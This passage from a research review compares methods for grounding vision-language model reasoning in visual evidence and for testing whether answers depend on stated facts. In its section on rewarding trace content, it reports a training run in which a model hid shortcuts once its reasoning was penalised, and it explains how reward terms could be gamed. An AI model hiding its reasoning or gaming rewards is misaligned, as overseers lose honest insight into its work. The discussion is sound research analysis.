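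Even when the models answered again without seeing the original answer, they still repeated the same error, or gave a compatible answer, in 79.0% of cases. Medical images are a difficult test, and false acceptance was 22 to 34 percentage points lower on general benchmarks, though a model can misread the same detail twice in any kind of image.

The four systems' checks differ in how independent they are of the original model. CoRGI and EVA rely on a VLM to interpret the evidence, so the checker can share the original model's blind spots. CART and FaithAct use a separate detector, although CART's visual score also draws on the model's own representation of the assertion. FaithAct's check is the most independent, but it covers little beyond whether objects exist.

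*Grounding the Score* (2026) separates misread images from faulty deductions when scoring several candidate solutions. It lists the visual facts that each step relies on and compares them with structured evidence that it extracts once from the image. This holds every step to the same standard, but an error in the evidence affects the scores of all steps that depend on it.

Asking the model a narrower question may work better than asking it to judge the whole answer again. Jin and colleagues had the model answer a second time without seeing its first answer. If the two answers disagreed, they turned the difference into a question about the image. For the mugs, if the answers were "three" and "two", they might ask which side of the plate the third mug is on. A fresh copy of the model examined the image without seeing either answer, and they used its observation to decide whether to keep the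 original answer. This caught 23.9% of the wrong answers that the model had accepted, but it also overturned 12.1% of the correct ones. If both answers contain the same error, there is no disagreement to test.

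## Training models to cite visual evidence

Checking facts at run time slows every answer, and the checker can make the same mistakes as the model. Training could avoid both problems by teaching the model to state the right facts. Attempts at this include Luo and colleagues' visual evidence reward, fine-tuning on SpatialChain's reference traces, and rewards for accurate coordinates. Other methods rebuild training traces from checked descriptions, train the model to prefer traces that match a scene graph, or use reinforcement learning with altered images.

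These methods usually add a fact schema together with new examples, descriptions from a stronger teacher model and many more training steps. To attribute a gain to the schema, a study needs a control model trained for as long on the same questions, with free-form reasoning traces from the same teacher.

### Traces rebuilt from checked descriptions

*Fact* (Gao, Yao and colleagues, 2024) makes training traces from programs like those of ViperGPT. GPT-3.5 writes a program for each question, and the method keeps the program only if it outputs the right answer. Software then edits the record of the run, removing branches the program never entered and keeping only the final value of any variable updated in a loop. A language model fills any gaps between the remaining sentences. Finally, existing VLMs try the question with and without the trace, and the method discards traces that mostly fail to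 correct the models' wrong answers.

As a control, Gao and colleagues trained a model on the same questions and answers without the traces. On GQA, the original OpenFlamingo-3B scored 30.1%, the control 30.9% and the model trained with traces 32.4%. On difficult counting questions, the scores were 59.3%, 61.8% and 65.7%, in the same order. Before the editing steps, traces from correct programs gave 30.8% on GQA, no better than the control, so concise traces mattered more there than correct programs alone. These models are now very old. The method trains the model to produce the answer and the trace as separate outputs, each from the image and question, so the answer doesn't have to depend on the trace.

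*VTPerception-R1* (Ding, Chen et al., 2025) uses image descriptions instead of the programs. A VLM such as GPT-4o captions each image, Grounding DINO lists the objects with their boxes, and another tool reads any text. Software merges the results into one description. A language model then writes a new trace from the question and this description alone. In a sample record, the question is what colour the mug on the left is, and the answer is white.

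A weighted sum of automatic scores determines which records to keep. The weights are typically 0.30 for the description, 0.35 for the reasoning, 0.30 for the answer and 0.05 for a fourth score. Good reasoning can therefore make up for a bad description. A record whose description scores 0.5 still gets 0.85 if its other scores are perfect, so a high total doesn't confirm each fact in the record.

Qwen2.5-VL-7B first learns from about 12,000 such records, with the description, reasoning and answer in separate sections. It then goes through reinforcement learning on about 22,000 questions, with the reward

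R = R_accuracy + R_format + R_visual + R_textual + R_repetition + R_consistency,

where each term has its own weight. The visual term uses a list K of key facts, which Ding and colleagues extract from the best trace by teacher models with about 72 billion parameters. If D is the set of facts in the model's description,

coverage = |K ∩ D| / |K|.

High coverage earns 1, medium coverage 0.5 and low coverage 0. The textual term uses the same scale for facts that the reasoning should take from written text, such as numbers and units. The consistency term is the share of items in the reasoning and answer that also appear in the description or question, but it drops to 0 if there is a clear conflict.

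None of these terms directly penalises an invented object. Suppose the key facts are the plate and the three mugs, and the description lists all four plus an invented silver spoon. Coverage is still 4/4. If the reasoning then mentions the spoon, the consistency term counts it as supported, because the spoon is in the description.

Across six benchmarks, the average score rose from 51.4 to 53.0 after fine-tuning and to 56.4 after reinforcement learning. But Ding and colleagues didn't test fine-tuning on free-form traces for the same questions or reinforcement learning that rewarded only the answers, and either might have produced much of the gain. Their ablation, which used a single pass of reinforcement learning, doesn't rule this out. Removing the visual term from the reward lowered the average by only 0.6 points, and even the version with every reward averaged 52.1, below the 53.0 that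 fine-tuning alone reached in the main results.

*Improving Reasoning in Vision-Language Models via Perception Verified Self-Training* (Sharma, Gupta and Sadbhawna, 2026) came closer to isolating the effect of the check. The model generates its own training traces, without a stronger teacher. Each trace consists of a caption, reasoning and a conclusion. One version of the method keeps every trace with the right answer. The other also requires the caption to pass two similarity tests, one against any text in the image and one against the image itself.

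With LLaVA-1.5-7B, adding the caption check raised accuracy from 49.8% to 60.7% on language questions and from 62.4% to 69.5% on common-sense questions. Both versions used the same template, so the gain came from the choice of training examples. The check is coarse, though, and might pass an otherwise good caption that includes one invented object, such as a spoon. The benefits also seem to shrink in better models. Sharma and colleagues' full method beat ordinary question-and-answer fine-tuning by 12 to 18 points with LLaVA-1.5-7B, but by only 2 to 4 points with Qwen2-VL-7B.

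### Preferring traces that match a scene graph

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SceneAlign*, train on pairs of traces, one that fits a scene graph and one that doesn't. GPT-4o writes the graph from the image, the question and the correct answer. The model under training receives all of these and writes the good trace. Software then alters the part of the graph that the good trace used. For the mugs, the alterations could be:

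| Change | Altered graph | Error it imitates |
|---|---|---|
| Swap | "Mug 1 left of plate" becomes "plate left of mug 1" | Confused relation |
| Replace | A window takes the place of the plate | Wrong object |
| Shorten | Mug 2 disappears | Missing fact |
| Overthink | A relation between the window and the table is added | Irrelevant detail |

The model writes each bad trace from an altered graph and the question, without the image or the answer.

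To avoid pairs that are too similar or too different, SceneAlign keeps an altered graph only if its overlap with the original is between 0.3 and 0.7. The overlap is the number of items the two graphs share divided by the number of distinct items in either graph, where an item is an attribute or an ordered pair of related objects. The mug graph has four colours and three pairs. Swapping one pair leaves 6 shared items out of 8, or 0.75, so the filter rejects the altered graph. Swapping two leaves 5 out of 9, or 0.56, which passes. The formula doesn't include the name of the relation, so a graph that only changes "left of" to "behind" has an overlap of 1 and is rejected as a duplicate.

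The model then learns from the pairs through direct preference optimisation (DPO). For a good trace τ⁺ and a bad trace τ⁻ in context x, the loss is

L = −log σ(β × [log(π(τ⁺ | x) / π_ref(τ⁺ | x)) − log(π(τ⁻ | x) / π_ref(τ⁻ | x))]).

Here π is the probability under the model in training, π_ref is the probability under a frozen copy, σ(z) is 1 / (1 + e^−z), and β is 0.1. At first the two models are identical, so the bracket is 0 and the loss is 0.69. If training raises the log-probability of the good trace by 5 and lowers that of the bad trace by 15, the bracket becomes 20 and the loss falls to 0.13.

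The model could learn to tell the traces apart without looking at the image. It had the correct answer when it wrote the good traces but not the bad ones, so it could just learn to prefer right answers. The context x also includes the correct graph, which the model can compare with each trace as text. Some bad traces are odd enough to reject without using the answer or the graph. In an example about a man inspecting a motorcycle, one bad trace has the motorcycle looking at the man. Another adds a building that is in the scene and still reaches the right conclusion, so training on that pair penalises irrelevance rather than hallucination.

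As a control, Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned each model on the good traces alone. The table gives the accuracy, in per cent, of the original model, this control and SceneAlign.

| Model | HallusionBench: original / control / SceneAlign | GQA: original / control / SceneAlign |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 34.3 / 53.3 / 58.3 | 69.4 / 69.6 / 69.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 57.7 / 62.1 / 65.4 | 62.4 / 63.0 / 63.0 |
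| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 57.3 / 60.3 / 62.9 | 71.8 / 71.4 / 71.4 |
| InternVL3-8B | 49.6 / 57.8 / 61.7 | 60.2 / 60.4 / 60.8 |
| LLaVA-Next-8B | 26.8 / 39.4 / 46.9 | 73.0 / 73.0 / 73.4 |

On HallusionBench, fine-tuning on the good traces accounts for over half of every model's gain, and the preference step adds 2.5 to 7.5 points. On GQA, that step adds at most 0.4 points. Such a small gain is surprising if the method works by teaching the model scene structure, which GQA tests.

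Two earlier methods that build bad traces from text or wrong answers scored about 42% on HallusionBench with LLaVA-Next-8B, compared with 46.9% for SceneAlign. This suggests that altered graphs make better negative examples, although the methods differ in other ways. All of these results measure only the final answers, so they don't show whether the traces contain fewer hallucinated steps.

### Hiding the evidence

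A model can cite the right mugs and still base its answer on a language prior. In *DeFacto*, Xu, Jing and colleagues (2026) discourage this by training on three versions of each image. With the original mug photograph, the model should answer "two". In the second version, masks cover the mugs and the plate, and the model should answer "unknown". In the third, masks cover irrelevant parts of the picture, and the model should again answer "two". Without the third version, the model could learn to answer "unknown" whenever an image contained a mask.

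The training set has about 100,000 images. Qwen2.5-VL names the things each question depends on, and a detector finds them. The model under training, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, writes boxes for the evidence, then short reasoning and an answer. Its reward is

R = R_answer + λ₁ R_format + λ₂ R_region.

The answer term depends on whether the evidence is visible:

| Response | Evidence visible | Evidence hidden |
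|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 1 | −γ_guess − γ_correct |
| Wrong answer | 0 | −γ_guess |
| "Unknown" | −γ_unknown | ρ |

All the constants are positive, so when the evidence is hidden, the right answer scores worst. The reasoning is that a model that says "two" without seeing a mug must have guessed or relied on a prior. When the evidence is visible, the region term rewards overlap (IoU) between the model's boxes and the evidence, subtracts overlap with irrelevant regions, and penalises writing no box.

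Xu and colleagues tested the parts of the method in stages. The table also includes the original model's scores from their main results. All scores are percentages.

| Version | VQAv2 | OKVQA | ScienceQA | VSR | DocVQA | TextVQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 67.0 | 58.9 | 83.0 | 63.6 | 92.0 | 79.1 | 73.9 |
| Fine-tuned on original images | 61.2 | 42.0 | 82.7 | 54.5 | 51.9 | 56.0 | 58.1 |
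| Fine-tuned on all three versions | 66.5 | 55.7 | 84.7 | 53.7 | 84.3 | 73.0 | 69.7 |
| With basic reinforcement learning | 70.4 | 56.9 | 85.9 | 58.4 | 85.4 | 72.8 | 71.6 |
| Full DeFacto | 72.1 | 61.7 | 83.6 | 71.0 | 94.0 | 82.9 | 77.6 |

The altered images appear to add 11.6 points during fine-tuning, but that gain is measured against a weakened baseline. Fine-tuning on the original images had cut the baseline's accuracy on DocVQA, a test of reading documents, from 92.0% to 51.9%. Only the full method beats the original model on average. Its last step adds two rewards at once, one for abstaining and one for choosing the right regions, so the ablation can't show which one helped.

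Xu and colleagues also masked hand-labelled evidence in a test set of 1,500 questions. DeFacto answered "unknown" 64.1% of the time, compared with 46.1% for GRIT and 33.1% for DeepEyes, two other models that reason with boxes. Xu and colleagues conclude that DeFacto's correct answers depend on the visual evidence. DeFacto clearly improves on the other two models, but despite its training, it still failed to abstain on more than a third of the questions. The test also measures whether answers depend on the image, not whether they depend on the boxes and reasoning that the model writes.

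### Training attention directly

*Faithful-MR1* (2026) trains the model's attention instead of rewarding facts in its trace. During fine-tuning, the model processes a special "focus" token before it reasons. Gemini-3-Flash has already drawn boxes around the relevant regions, using the correct answer as a guide. If s is the share of the focus token's attention that falls inside the boxes, the extra loss is

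L_focus = −0.8 log s − 0.2 log(1 − s).

The loss is lowest, at 0.50, when s is 0.8, meaning that 80% of the attention falls on the mugs and the plate. If only 20% does, the loss is 1.33. Training adds a tenth of this loss to the ordinary loss.

Reinforcement learning then uses masked images, but with a different purpose from DeFacto's. Software runs each response through the model twice, with the evidence visible and with it masked, and compares the predictions for each token:

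D_t = Σ p(w) log(p(w) / p̃(w)), summed over every possible next token w,

where p is the probability with the real image and p̃ the probability with the masked one. Suppose the model is about to state the number of mugs. With the real image, it gives "two" a probability of 0.9 and "three" 0.1, but with the mask it gives each 0.5. Then D_t is 0.37, which marks the number as dependent on the evidence. A word that is equally likely either way has a D_t of 0.

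The method calculates

g = average attention to the image from evidence-dependent tokens / average attention to the image from other tokens.

A correct response earns a bonus if g exceeds 2. Wrong responses can't earn it.

*Faithful-MR1* has the most informative controls of these methods. The scores are averages over seven benchmarks for Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 45.5 |
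| Reinforcement learning on answers | 47.9 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning on answers | 48.6 |
| Fine-tuning with the attention loss, then reinforcement learning on answers | 49.2 |
| Full method | 51.3 |

Ordinary training accounts for 3.1 of the 5.8 points gained, and the two attention steps account for the other 2.7. The attention loss alone added 0.6 points, which could be due to chance. Both attention steps rely on Gemini's boxes, so part of their effect may come from a stronger model's ability to locate the relevant parts of an image.

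The paper also examines how models use visual facts on 788 geometry problems. Gemini-3-Flash listed the facts each problem required, then judged whether a trace stated them and used them in its argument. In the table below, the fourth column is the product of the second and third columns.

| Model | Needed facts stated (%) | Stated facts used (%) | Needed facts stated and used (%) | Accuracy (%) |
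|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 65.2 | 63.3 | 41.3 | 26.5 |
| VPPO | 65.1 | 62.9 | 40.9 | 41.9 |
| Faithful-MR1 | 61.3 | 66.7 | 40.9 | 45.1 |
| Vision-R1-7B | 70.2 | 54.3 | 38.1 | 41.4 |
| Vision-SR1-7B | 74.6 | 49.4 | 36.9 | 41.8 |

The model from *Faithful-MR1* was 18.6 points more accurate than the original model, a gain the paper attributes to more faithful use of facts, but it stated and used about the same share of the needed facts. Its traces were shorter, at 325 tokens instead of 401, and contained fewer unused facts. VPPO, which concentrates training on tokens that depend on the image, was 15.4 points more accurate than the original and also used facts at almost the same rate. Something else, perhaps better mathematical skill, must explain most of the gain in accuracy.

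### Summaries before reasoning in video

Wang, Xu and colleagues at Amazon and Stony Brook University tested a looser structure in *Reinforcing Structured Chain-of-Thought for Video Understanding*. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B to summarise a video's events in order, then think, then answer. Their method, SDRL, uses reinforcement learning without any fine-tuning first.

The model writes eight responses to each question. Since the summaries in these responses all describe the same video, SDRL assumes that good ones should agree. It compares each summary, position by position, with the average of the summaries that led to correct answers. In training, tokens at the positions with the most disagreement get half as much weight as tokens at the positions with the least. In the thinking section, SDRL gives uncertain tokens more weight but scales all weights by the share of wrong answers. If six of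 the eight answers are right, the thinking section gets a quarter of its usual weight. A weakness is that all eight summaries can contain the same mistake.

The paper compares SDRL with free-form training on what it describes as the same data, about 260,000 examples. SDRL beat the version of Video-R1 trained only with reinforcement learning on all six shared benchmarks, by 0.9 to 4.8 points. Among these studies, this comparison is the closest to the control that the question needs. But SDRL also changes the token weights, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the summary. The ablation doesn't resolve this, because the main text doesn't specify whether the ablation's baseline had ordinary reinforcement learning.

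The reported gains also depend on the baseline. Across seven benchmarks, the untrained model averaged 58.7%. Prompting it to begin with a summary lowered the average to 55.7%, and training then raised it to 60.6%. The trained model therefore scored 4.9 points higher than the untrained model with the summary prompt, but only 1.9 points higher than the untrained model without it.

In one of the paper's examples, the model is asked which action comes first in a video about making dosas, a kind of Indian pancake. Its summary starts with mixing the batter, and its thinking section concludes that mixing comes first. The model then gives the correct answer, "separate the batter into smaller portions". Wang and colleagues present this as evidence of better grounding, but the answer contradicts the model's reasoning.

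### Structure, extra data and stronger teachers

The methods differ in how much help they get from other models and in what their controls can rule out.

| Method | Help from other models | Closest control | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact | Programs from GPT-3.5 | Same questions and answers, no traces | Whether free-form traces would do as well |
| VTPerception-R1 | Descriptions from a VLM such as GPT-4o, key facts from 72B models | None for the schema as a whole | How much comes from structure, teachers or training |
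| Sharma and colleagues' method | Tools that check captions | Same template, no caption check | Whether the template itself helps |
| SceneAlign | Graphs from GPT-4o | Fine-tuning on the good traces | Whether those traces needed a graph |
| DeFacto | Boxes from a detector | Reinforcement learning without the new rewards | Which new reward helped |
| Faithful-MR1 | Boxes from Gemini-3-Flash | Same data and training, no attention terms | How much comes from Gemini's boxes |
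| SDRL | None in the self-supervised version | Free-form reinforcement learning on the same data | Whether the summary or the weighting helped |

No study compares a fact schema with free-form traces from the same teacher while keeping everything else equal, so none has shown that writing facts in a fixed form causes the gains. The available controls indicate that selecting traces with better captions, preference training, and attention rewards can help, but much of the reported gain often comes from ordinary training.

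### The risk in rewarding what a trace says

A reward for citing evidence can improve the text of a trace without changing how the model reaches its answer. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) describes a related case, a training run in which the model's written reasoning was accidentally subject to a penalty for taking shortcuts. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

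The accident suggests that a cleaner trace is weak evidence of better grounding when the training reward was based on the trace. A model that lost points for mentioning the spoon could stop mentioning it and still be influenced by the idea of a laid breakfast table. The accident doesn't show that grounding rewards fail, because it concerned shortcuts rather than visual facts and involved a penalty, whereas most grounding rewards are bonuses.

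The geometry results in *Faithful-MR1* fit this concern. Vision-SR1, whose training rewards its visual descriptions, included more of the needed facts in its output than any other model in the comparison but used the smallest share of them. Vision-R1, which *Faithful-MR1* describes as trained with rewards for answers, shows a milder version of the same pattern, so rewarding descriptions can't be the whole explanation.

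VTPerception-R1's visual and consistency terms are especially easy to satisfy with words alone, because they depend only on text. DeFacto's answer term is harder to satisfy this way, because the software changes the image and the correct response changes with it. Faithful-MR1's attention reward has a different loophole, because a model can earn it by reducing attention to the image at tokens that don't depend on the evidence. If attention to the image is 0.10 at evidence-dependent tokens and 0.08 elsewhere, g is 1.25. Cutting the second figure to 0.04 raises g to 2.5 and earns the bonus, with no more attention to the mugs than before.

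## Whether the answer depends on the stated facts

A model can state the right facts and still reach its answer without using them. To test for this, researchers change or remove part of the trace, swap the image, or make the model answer before it explains, and then check whether the answer changes. Yan and colleagues did this for coordinates. The same approach works for any stated fact, but its results are easy to misread.

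### Tests for written reasoning

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, introduced the standard tests, using text-only models. They collected traces from a 175-billion-parameter model on eight sets of multiple-choice questions and altered them in four ways:

- They cut the trace short and asked for the answer.
- They put a mistake into one sentence and let the model continue from there.
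- They replaced the whole trace with dots.
- They had another model reword the start of the trace.

In one question, the model's answer clearly followed the trace. In that question, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those own at least four, so the correct product is 7.2%. When the altered trace had 20% instead of 24%, the model calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%.

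How much the model's answers depended on its reasoning trace varied widely between tasks. Without the trace, the model gave a different answer on more than 60% of algebra problems, but on less than 10% of the questions in each of three school science sets. This dependence had little relation to how much reasoning improved accuracy. Logic questions from a civil service exam showed the second-highest dependence, after algebra, but reasoning raised accuracy on them by only one point.

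Dots did not improve accuracy, so extra computing time does not explain why traces helped. Rewording the traces made little difference, which suggests that the benefit didn't come from information hidden in the phrasing. Larger models tended to depend less on their traces. On seven of the eight tasks, reasoning changed a 13-billion-parameter model's answer more often than the 175-billion-parameter model's, probably because the larger model could more often answer correctly without a trace.

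A VLM complicates these tests because it can also get the answer from the image. If a trace lists two red mugs to the left of the plate and one to the right, and the model answers "two", it may have used the trace or counted the mugs in the image.

| Intervention | If the answer stays "two" | If the answer changes |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the list | The model didn't need the list, but may have used it when it was there | The list mattered, or the gap confused the model |
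| Move a mug to the right in the list | The model ignored the list, or looked again and overruled it | The answer depends on the list, at least when the list is wrong |
| Add a third mug on the left of the image and keep the list | The model followed the list or a language prior | The model used the image directly |
| Ask for the answer before the list | The list wasn't needed, or would have led to the same answer | The order mattered, perhaps only through the format |

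Deleting the list is the weakest test, because either the image or the list is enough to support the answer "two". A test in which the image and the list conflict is more informative, but a model that follows an edited list may still not have relied on its original one.

Lanham and colleagues note that they have no independent view of the model's real reasoning, and that each test can rule out only one kind of unfaithfulness. Later work sometimes uses a simpler rule. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) describes a metric that replaces the trace with three dots and counts the trace as unfaithful if the answer stays the same. By that rule, a correct list of mugs would be unfaithful whenever the model could also count the mugs directly.

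### Swapping one scene graph for another

In *Rationale-Enhanced Decoding for Multi-modal Chain-of-Thought*, Yamaguchi, Nishida and Chijiwa (2025) tested whether VLMs use the content of their own rationales, the text they write before answering. They had Gemma-3 write either a description or a scene graph for questions from GQA, using the prompts of Mitra and colleagues. They then replaced each rationale with one written for a different image and question.

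When the image was present, replacing a model's scene graphs with irrelevant ones hardly changed its score. Gemma-3-12B scored 44.5% with its own scene graphs and 44.3% with irrelevant ones. The smaller Gemma-3-4B scored 44.5% and 44.4%, but only 40.0% without a graph, so its 4.5-point gain from scene graphs hardly depended on their content.

Without the image, the 12B model scored 44.2% with its own graphs and 10.3% when they were swapped for irrelevant ones. So it could answer from a graph, but mostly didn't when it also had the image. In a measurement of attention in a middle layer, the rationale also contributed much less when the image was present.

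The swap doesn't show what the model would do with a plausible false graph, because it is sensible to ignore a graph of a beach when the question is about mugs. Equal accuracy also doesn't mean that every answer stayed the same, since gains on some questions can cancel losses on others. And the result doesn't hold for every model, since an unrelated graph lowered the accuracy of the older LLaVA-1.5 in Mitra and colleagues' tests.

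### Rationale-enhanced decoding

Yamaguchi and colleagues propose a remedy that needs no training, rationale-enhanced decoding (RED). The model first writes its rationale r as usual. For each token w of the answer, it then makes two separate predictions, one from the image I and the question q, the other from the rationale and the question. RED multiplies them:

P_RED(w) ∝ P(w | I, q) × P(w | r, q)^λ.

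Both predictions also depend on the answer so far. The number λ sets the weight of the rationale. The researchers used separate validation data to choose it for each case from values between 0.1 and 10.

Suppose that from the image alone, the model gives "two" a probability of 0.6 and "three" 0.4. From a correct list of mugs, it gives "two" 0.9 and "three" 0.1. With λ = 1, the products are 0.54 and 0.04, so after normalizing, the combined probability of "two" is 0.93. An answer needs support from both sources to score well. Averaging the two predictions would let an answer score well with support from only one source, and it did worse in the paper's tests, scoring 44.7% on GQA with Gemma-3-12B compared with 47.5% for RED.

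The paper also proves that RED is optimal in a specific sense. It maximises

E[log P(w | r, q)] − (1/λ) × KL,

where E is the average over the tokens RED might choose, and KL measures how far RED's distribution departs from the image-only one. In other words, RED agrees with the rationale as much as possible for a given departure from the image. That doesn't guarantee the most accurate answer, since the rationale may be wrong.

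With Qwen2.5-VL-7B, RED scored 70.6% on MathVista, compared with 64.7% for direct answers and 61.3% for ordinary reasoning. On MMMU, a test of college-level questions, RED scored 61.6%, compared with 50.3% for direct answers and 55.5% for ordinary reasoning. In a test on Gemma-3-12B, RED took about 4% less time than ordinary reasoning because the context for each prediction is shorter, but it used slightly more memory.

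One of the largest gains should be treated with caution. On the counting questions of SEED-Bench, Qwen's score rose from 32.0% for direct answers to 73.8% with RED and written descriptions. The direct-answer score is close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options, and ordinary reasoning barely improved it, so RED may have corrected the form of the answers as well as their content.

### When the rationale is wrong

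If the list in the example wrongly puts all three mugs on the left, the same calculation favours the wrong answer. The list now gives "three" a probability of 0.9, so the products are 0.06 for "two" and 0.36 for "three", and the combined probability of "two" falls to 0.14. The image favoured "two", the right answer, but the false list outweighed it. With these numbers, the false list outweighs the image whenever λ is above about 0.18.

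Yamaguchi and colleagues tested this on GQA with better and worse scene graphs. All scores are percentages.

| Model | No graph | Own graph, ordinary decoding | Own graph, RED | GPT-4's graph, RED | Irrelevant graph, ordinary decoding | Irrelevant graph, RED |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 40.0 | 44.5 | 45.9 | 48.9 | 44.4 | 39.4 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 45.3 | 44.5 | 47.5 | 50.0 | 44.3 | 43.3 |
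| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 60.9 | 46.7 | 61.9 | 63.1 | 51.8 | 41.7 |
| Llama3-LLaVA-Next-8B | 65.2 | 60.4 | 65.9 | 67.9 | 60.9 | 58.7 |

With RED, better graphs led to better answers and irrelevant graphs to worse ones, which is good evidence that the answers depended on the graphs. But irrelevant graphs lowered all four models' scores by 0.6 to 19.1 points compared with using no graph. For the last three models, much of RED's advantage over ordinary decoding also comes from undoing the harm caused by scene graphs. Their own graphs raised their scores by only 0.7 to 2.2 points over direct answers.

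The threshold for two-pass prompting, p > (d − b) / (a − b), gives a rough estimate of how good the graphs need to be. Let a be RED's accuracy with GPT-4's graphs, b its accuracy with irrelevant ones, and d the accuracy without a graph. RED then helps Gemma-3-12B if p, the share of its graphs that are as useful as GPT-4's, is at least 30% and the rest are irrelevant. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, p must be at least 90%. The estimate is rough because real graphs can be partly wrong. A graph with one wrong relation still contains useful facts, but its error may be more convincing than a graph of another scene.

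RED also can't compare the rationale with the image, because each of its two predictions uses only one of them. If the list includes a silver spoon, neither prediction can show that it is the false entry.

Causal faithfulness has this drawback in general, because an answer that depends on the list of mugs inherits its mistakes. Mistakes in the list would not affect an answer that ignored it, but then even an accurate list would play no part in producing the answer. The 2018 system of Yi and colleagues was an extreme case because it answered only from its table of objects. Such a design would suit photographs only if the facts were about as reliable as they were for computer-generated scenes.

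### Explaining before or after answering

In *Evaluating Explanation-Driven Vision-Language Reasoning via Generation Order Interventions*, Liang, Rippe and colleagues (2026) changed the order of the output instead of its content. The model wrote a short explanation and an answer as two fields of a JSON record, in either order. If the answer comes first, it can't depend on the explanation, which the model hasn't written yet.

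The researchers tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B and LLaVA-1.5-7B on three tasks: answering questions that need outside knowledge (A-OKVQA), judging whether an image supports or contradicts a statement (e-SNLI-VE), and matching images to captions (Winoground). Their consistency score is the share of questions that a model answers the same way in both orders. The table shows results without extra training, in per cent. The e-SNLI-VE results are F1 scores, and the others are accuracy.

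| Model and task | Explanation first | Answer first | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, A-OKVQA, easy questions | 86.2 | 87.8 | 91.5 |
| Qwen, e-SNLI-VE, contradictions | 79.2 | 52.1 | 58.1 |
| Qwen, Winoground, first image is correct | 71.5 | 42.5 | 66.5 |
| Qwen, Winoground, second image is correct | 55.5 | 82.5 | 71.5 |
| LLaVA, Winoground, first image is correct | 94.7 | 95.0 | 94.6 |
| LLaVA, Winoground, second image is correct | 0.8 | 0.8 | 98.7 |

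Liang and colleagues treat high consistency as a sign of faithfulness because they expect an explanation that reflects the real reasoning to fit the answer in either order. The argument of Lanham and colleagues suggests the opposite, because an answer that stays the same without the explanation probably didn't depend on it. High consistency is compatible with both interpretations.

LLaVA's Winoground scores show why consistency can't be used to measure faithfulness. The model chose the first image almost every time, so its answers were highly consistent but had little to do with the images or the explanations. After fine-tuning on answers with explanations, it chose the second image much more often when that was correct, in 50.5% to 65.0% of cases. Its consistency on those questions fell from 98.7% to 52.5%, even though its answers had become less biased.

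Qwen's large differences on Winoground arose mostly because the order of explanation and answer changed which image it preferred, without improving its ability to match captions. Averaged over the two rows, its accuracy was 63.5% with the explanation first and 62.5% with the answer first. The 27-point gain in the contradiction result is better evidence that explaining first can help. But answers given after an explanation were more likely to break the required format, so some of the disagreement between the two orders may come from the software that extracted the answers.

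Fine-tuning nearly eliminated such format errors and raised Qwen's consistency on contradictions to 93.5%. Writing the explanation first then no longer helped, as Qwen scored 87.4% that way and 88.4% when it answered first. In one example, the fine-tuned LLaVA correctly answered that some orange vehicles at an airport were for air traffic, but its explanation called them passenger shuttles. The paper concludes that writing the explanation first requires larger models, but both models it tested have about 7 billion parameters.

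### Whether evidence supports the right option

An answer can depend on a fact in the wrong way. Suppose a model has to name the colour of a plate, and a close-up of a mug gives the reading "red". The reading is true but irrelevant, so it shouldn't make "red" more likely. If the question is about the mug's colour instead, the same reading should make "red" more likely.

*Visual Evidence Under Cross-Examination* (2026) builds a benchmark, CROSS-Bench, around such changes. It has 28,000 multiple-choice questions, of which 960 are for intervention tests and 707 of those allow a switch to a different object or fact. Two scores describe what happens after the switch:

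transfer = rise in the new right answer / original rise in the old one, up to a maximum of 1,

leakage = remaining rise in the old right answer / original rise in the old one.

Each rise is measured from the model's probabilities for the first question without the added evidence, and a fall counts as zero. Suppose a close-up of the plate raises "blue" by 0.40. After the switch to the mug, "red" rises by 0.20 and "blue" is still up by 0.10. Transfer is 0.20/0.40 = 0.5, and leakage is 0.10/0.40 = 0.25. Both measures are averaged over the questions where the original evidence helped by more than one percentage point.

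The next table shows results for models with about 7 billion parameters. DeepEyes and TreeVGR are the box-writing models that Zhang, Zhong and colleagues studied. The last four rows use Qwen2.5-VL-7B with the same automatic readings of the image and differ only in how those readings affect the answer.

| System | Accuracy (%) | Transfer | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, no added evidence | 64.9 | – | – |
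| DeepEyes | 75.1 | 0.46 | 0.28 |
| TreeVGR | 74.0 | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| Readings placed in the prompt | 70.7 | 0.11 | 0.90 |
| Unconstrained fusion | 84.6 | 0.07 | 0.66 |
| Capacity-matched fusion | 84.3 | 0.51 | 0.29 |
| RIVET | 83.3 | 0.65 | 0.21 |

The fusion systems are small trained networks that use the readings to adjust each option's probability. The unconstrained system was the most accurate, but it mostly kept favouring the old answer after the switch. RIVET, the paper's own method, records which object each reading belongs to and works out separately how the readings bear on each option. It was 1.3 points less accurate than the unconstrained system but transferred nine times as much of the effect. When the researchers shuffled RIVET's links between readings and objects, accuracy on the full test set fell only from 71.3% to 71.0%, while transfer fell from 0.65 to 0.30, so a system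 can evidently answer well even when it assigns evidence to the wrong objects.

Placing the readings in the prompt is the closest of these methods to a written fact schema. It raised accuracy by almost six points, but little of the evidence's effect moved to the new answer. Schemas may therefore also improve accuracy without making answers depend much on the stated facts, although the result on the evidence's effect covers only the 248 questions on which the readings had helped.

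The switch changes the question and the evidence together, so some of the change in probabilities may come from the question alone. A second test avoids this by keeping the question fixed. Relevant evidence raised the log-probability of the right answer by 0.229 with RIVET and 0.225 with capacity-matched fusion. Evidence about the wrong object or role raised it by only 0.022 with RIVET, compared with 0.063 with capacity-matched fusion. On a smaller set of independently written questions, RIVET's lead in transfer was statistically inconclusive.

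### Listing the candidates and picking one anyway

In *Seeing Is Not Enough*, Dai, Huang and colleagues (2026) study a simpler failure. Someone asks "What color is the car?" about a photograph with several cars of different colours. The model lists all the colours correctly, then gives just one as the answer. The equivalent for the mugs would be asking which side of the plate the red mug is on when there are red mugs on both sides.

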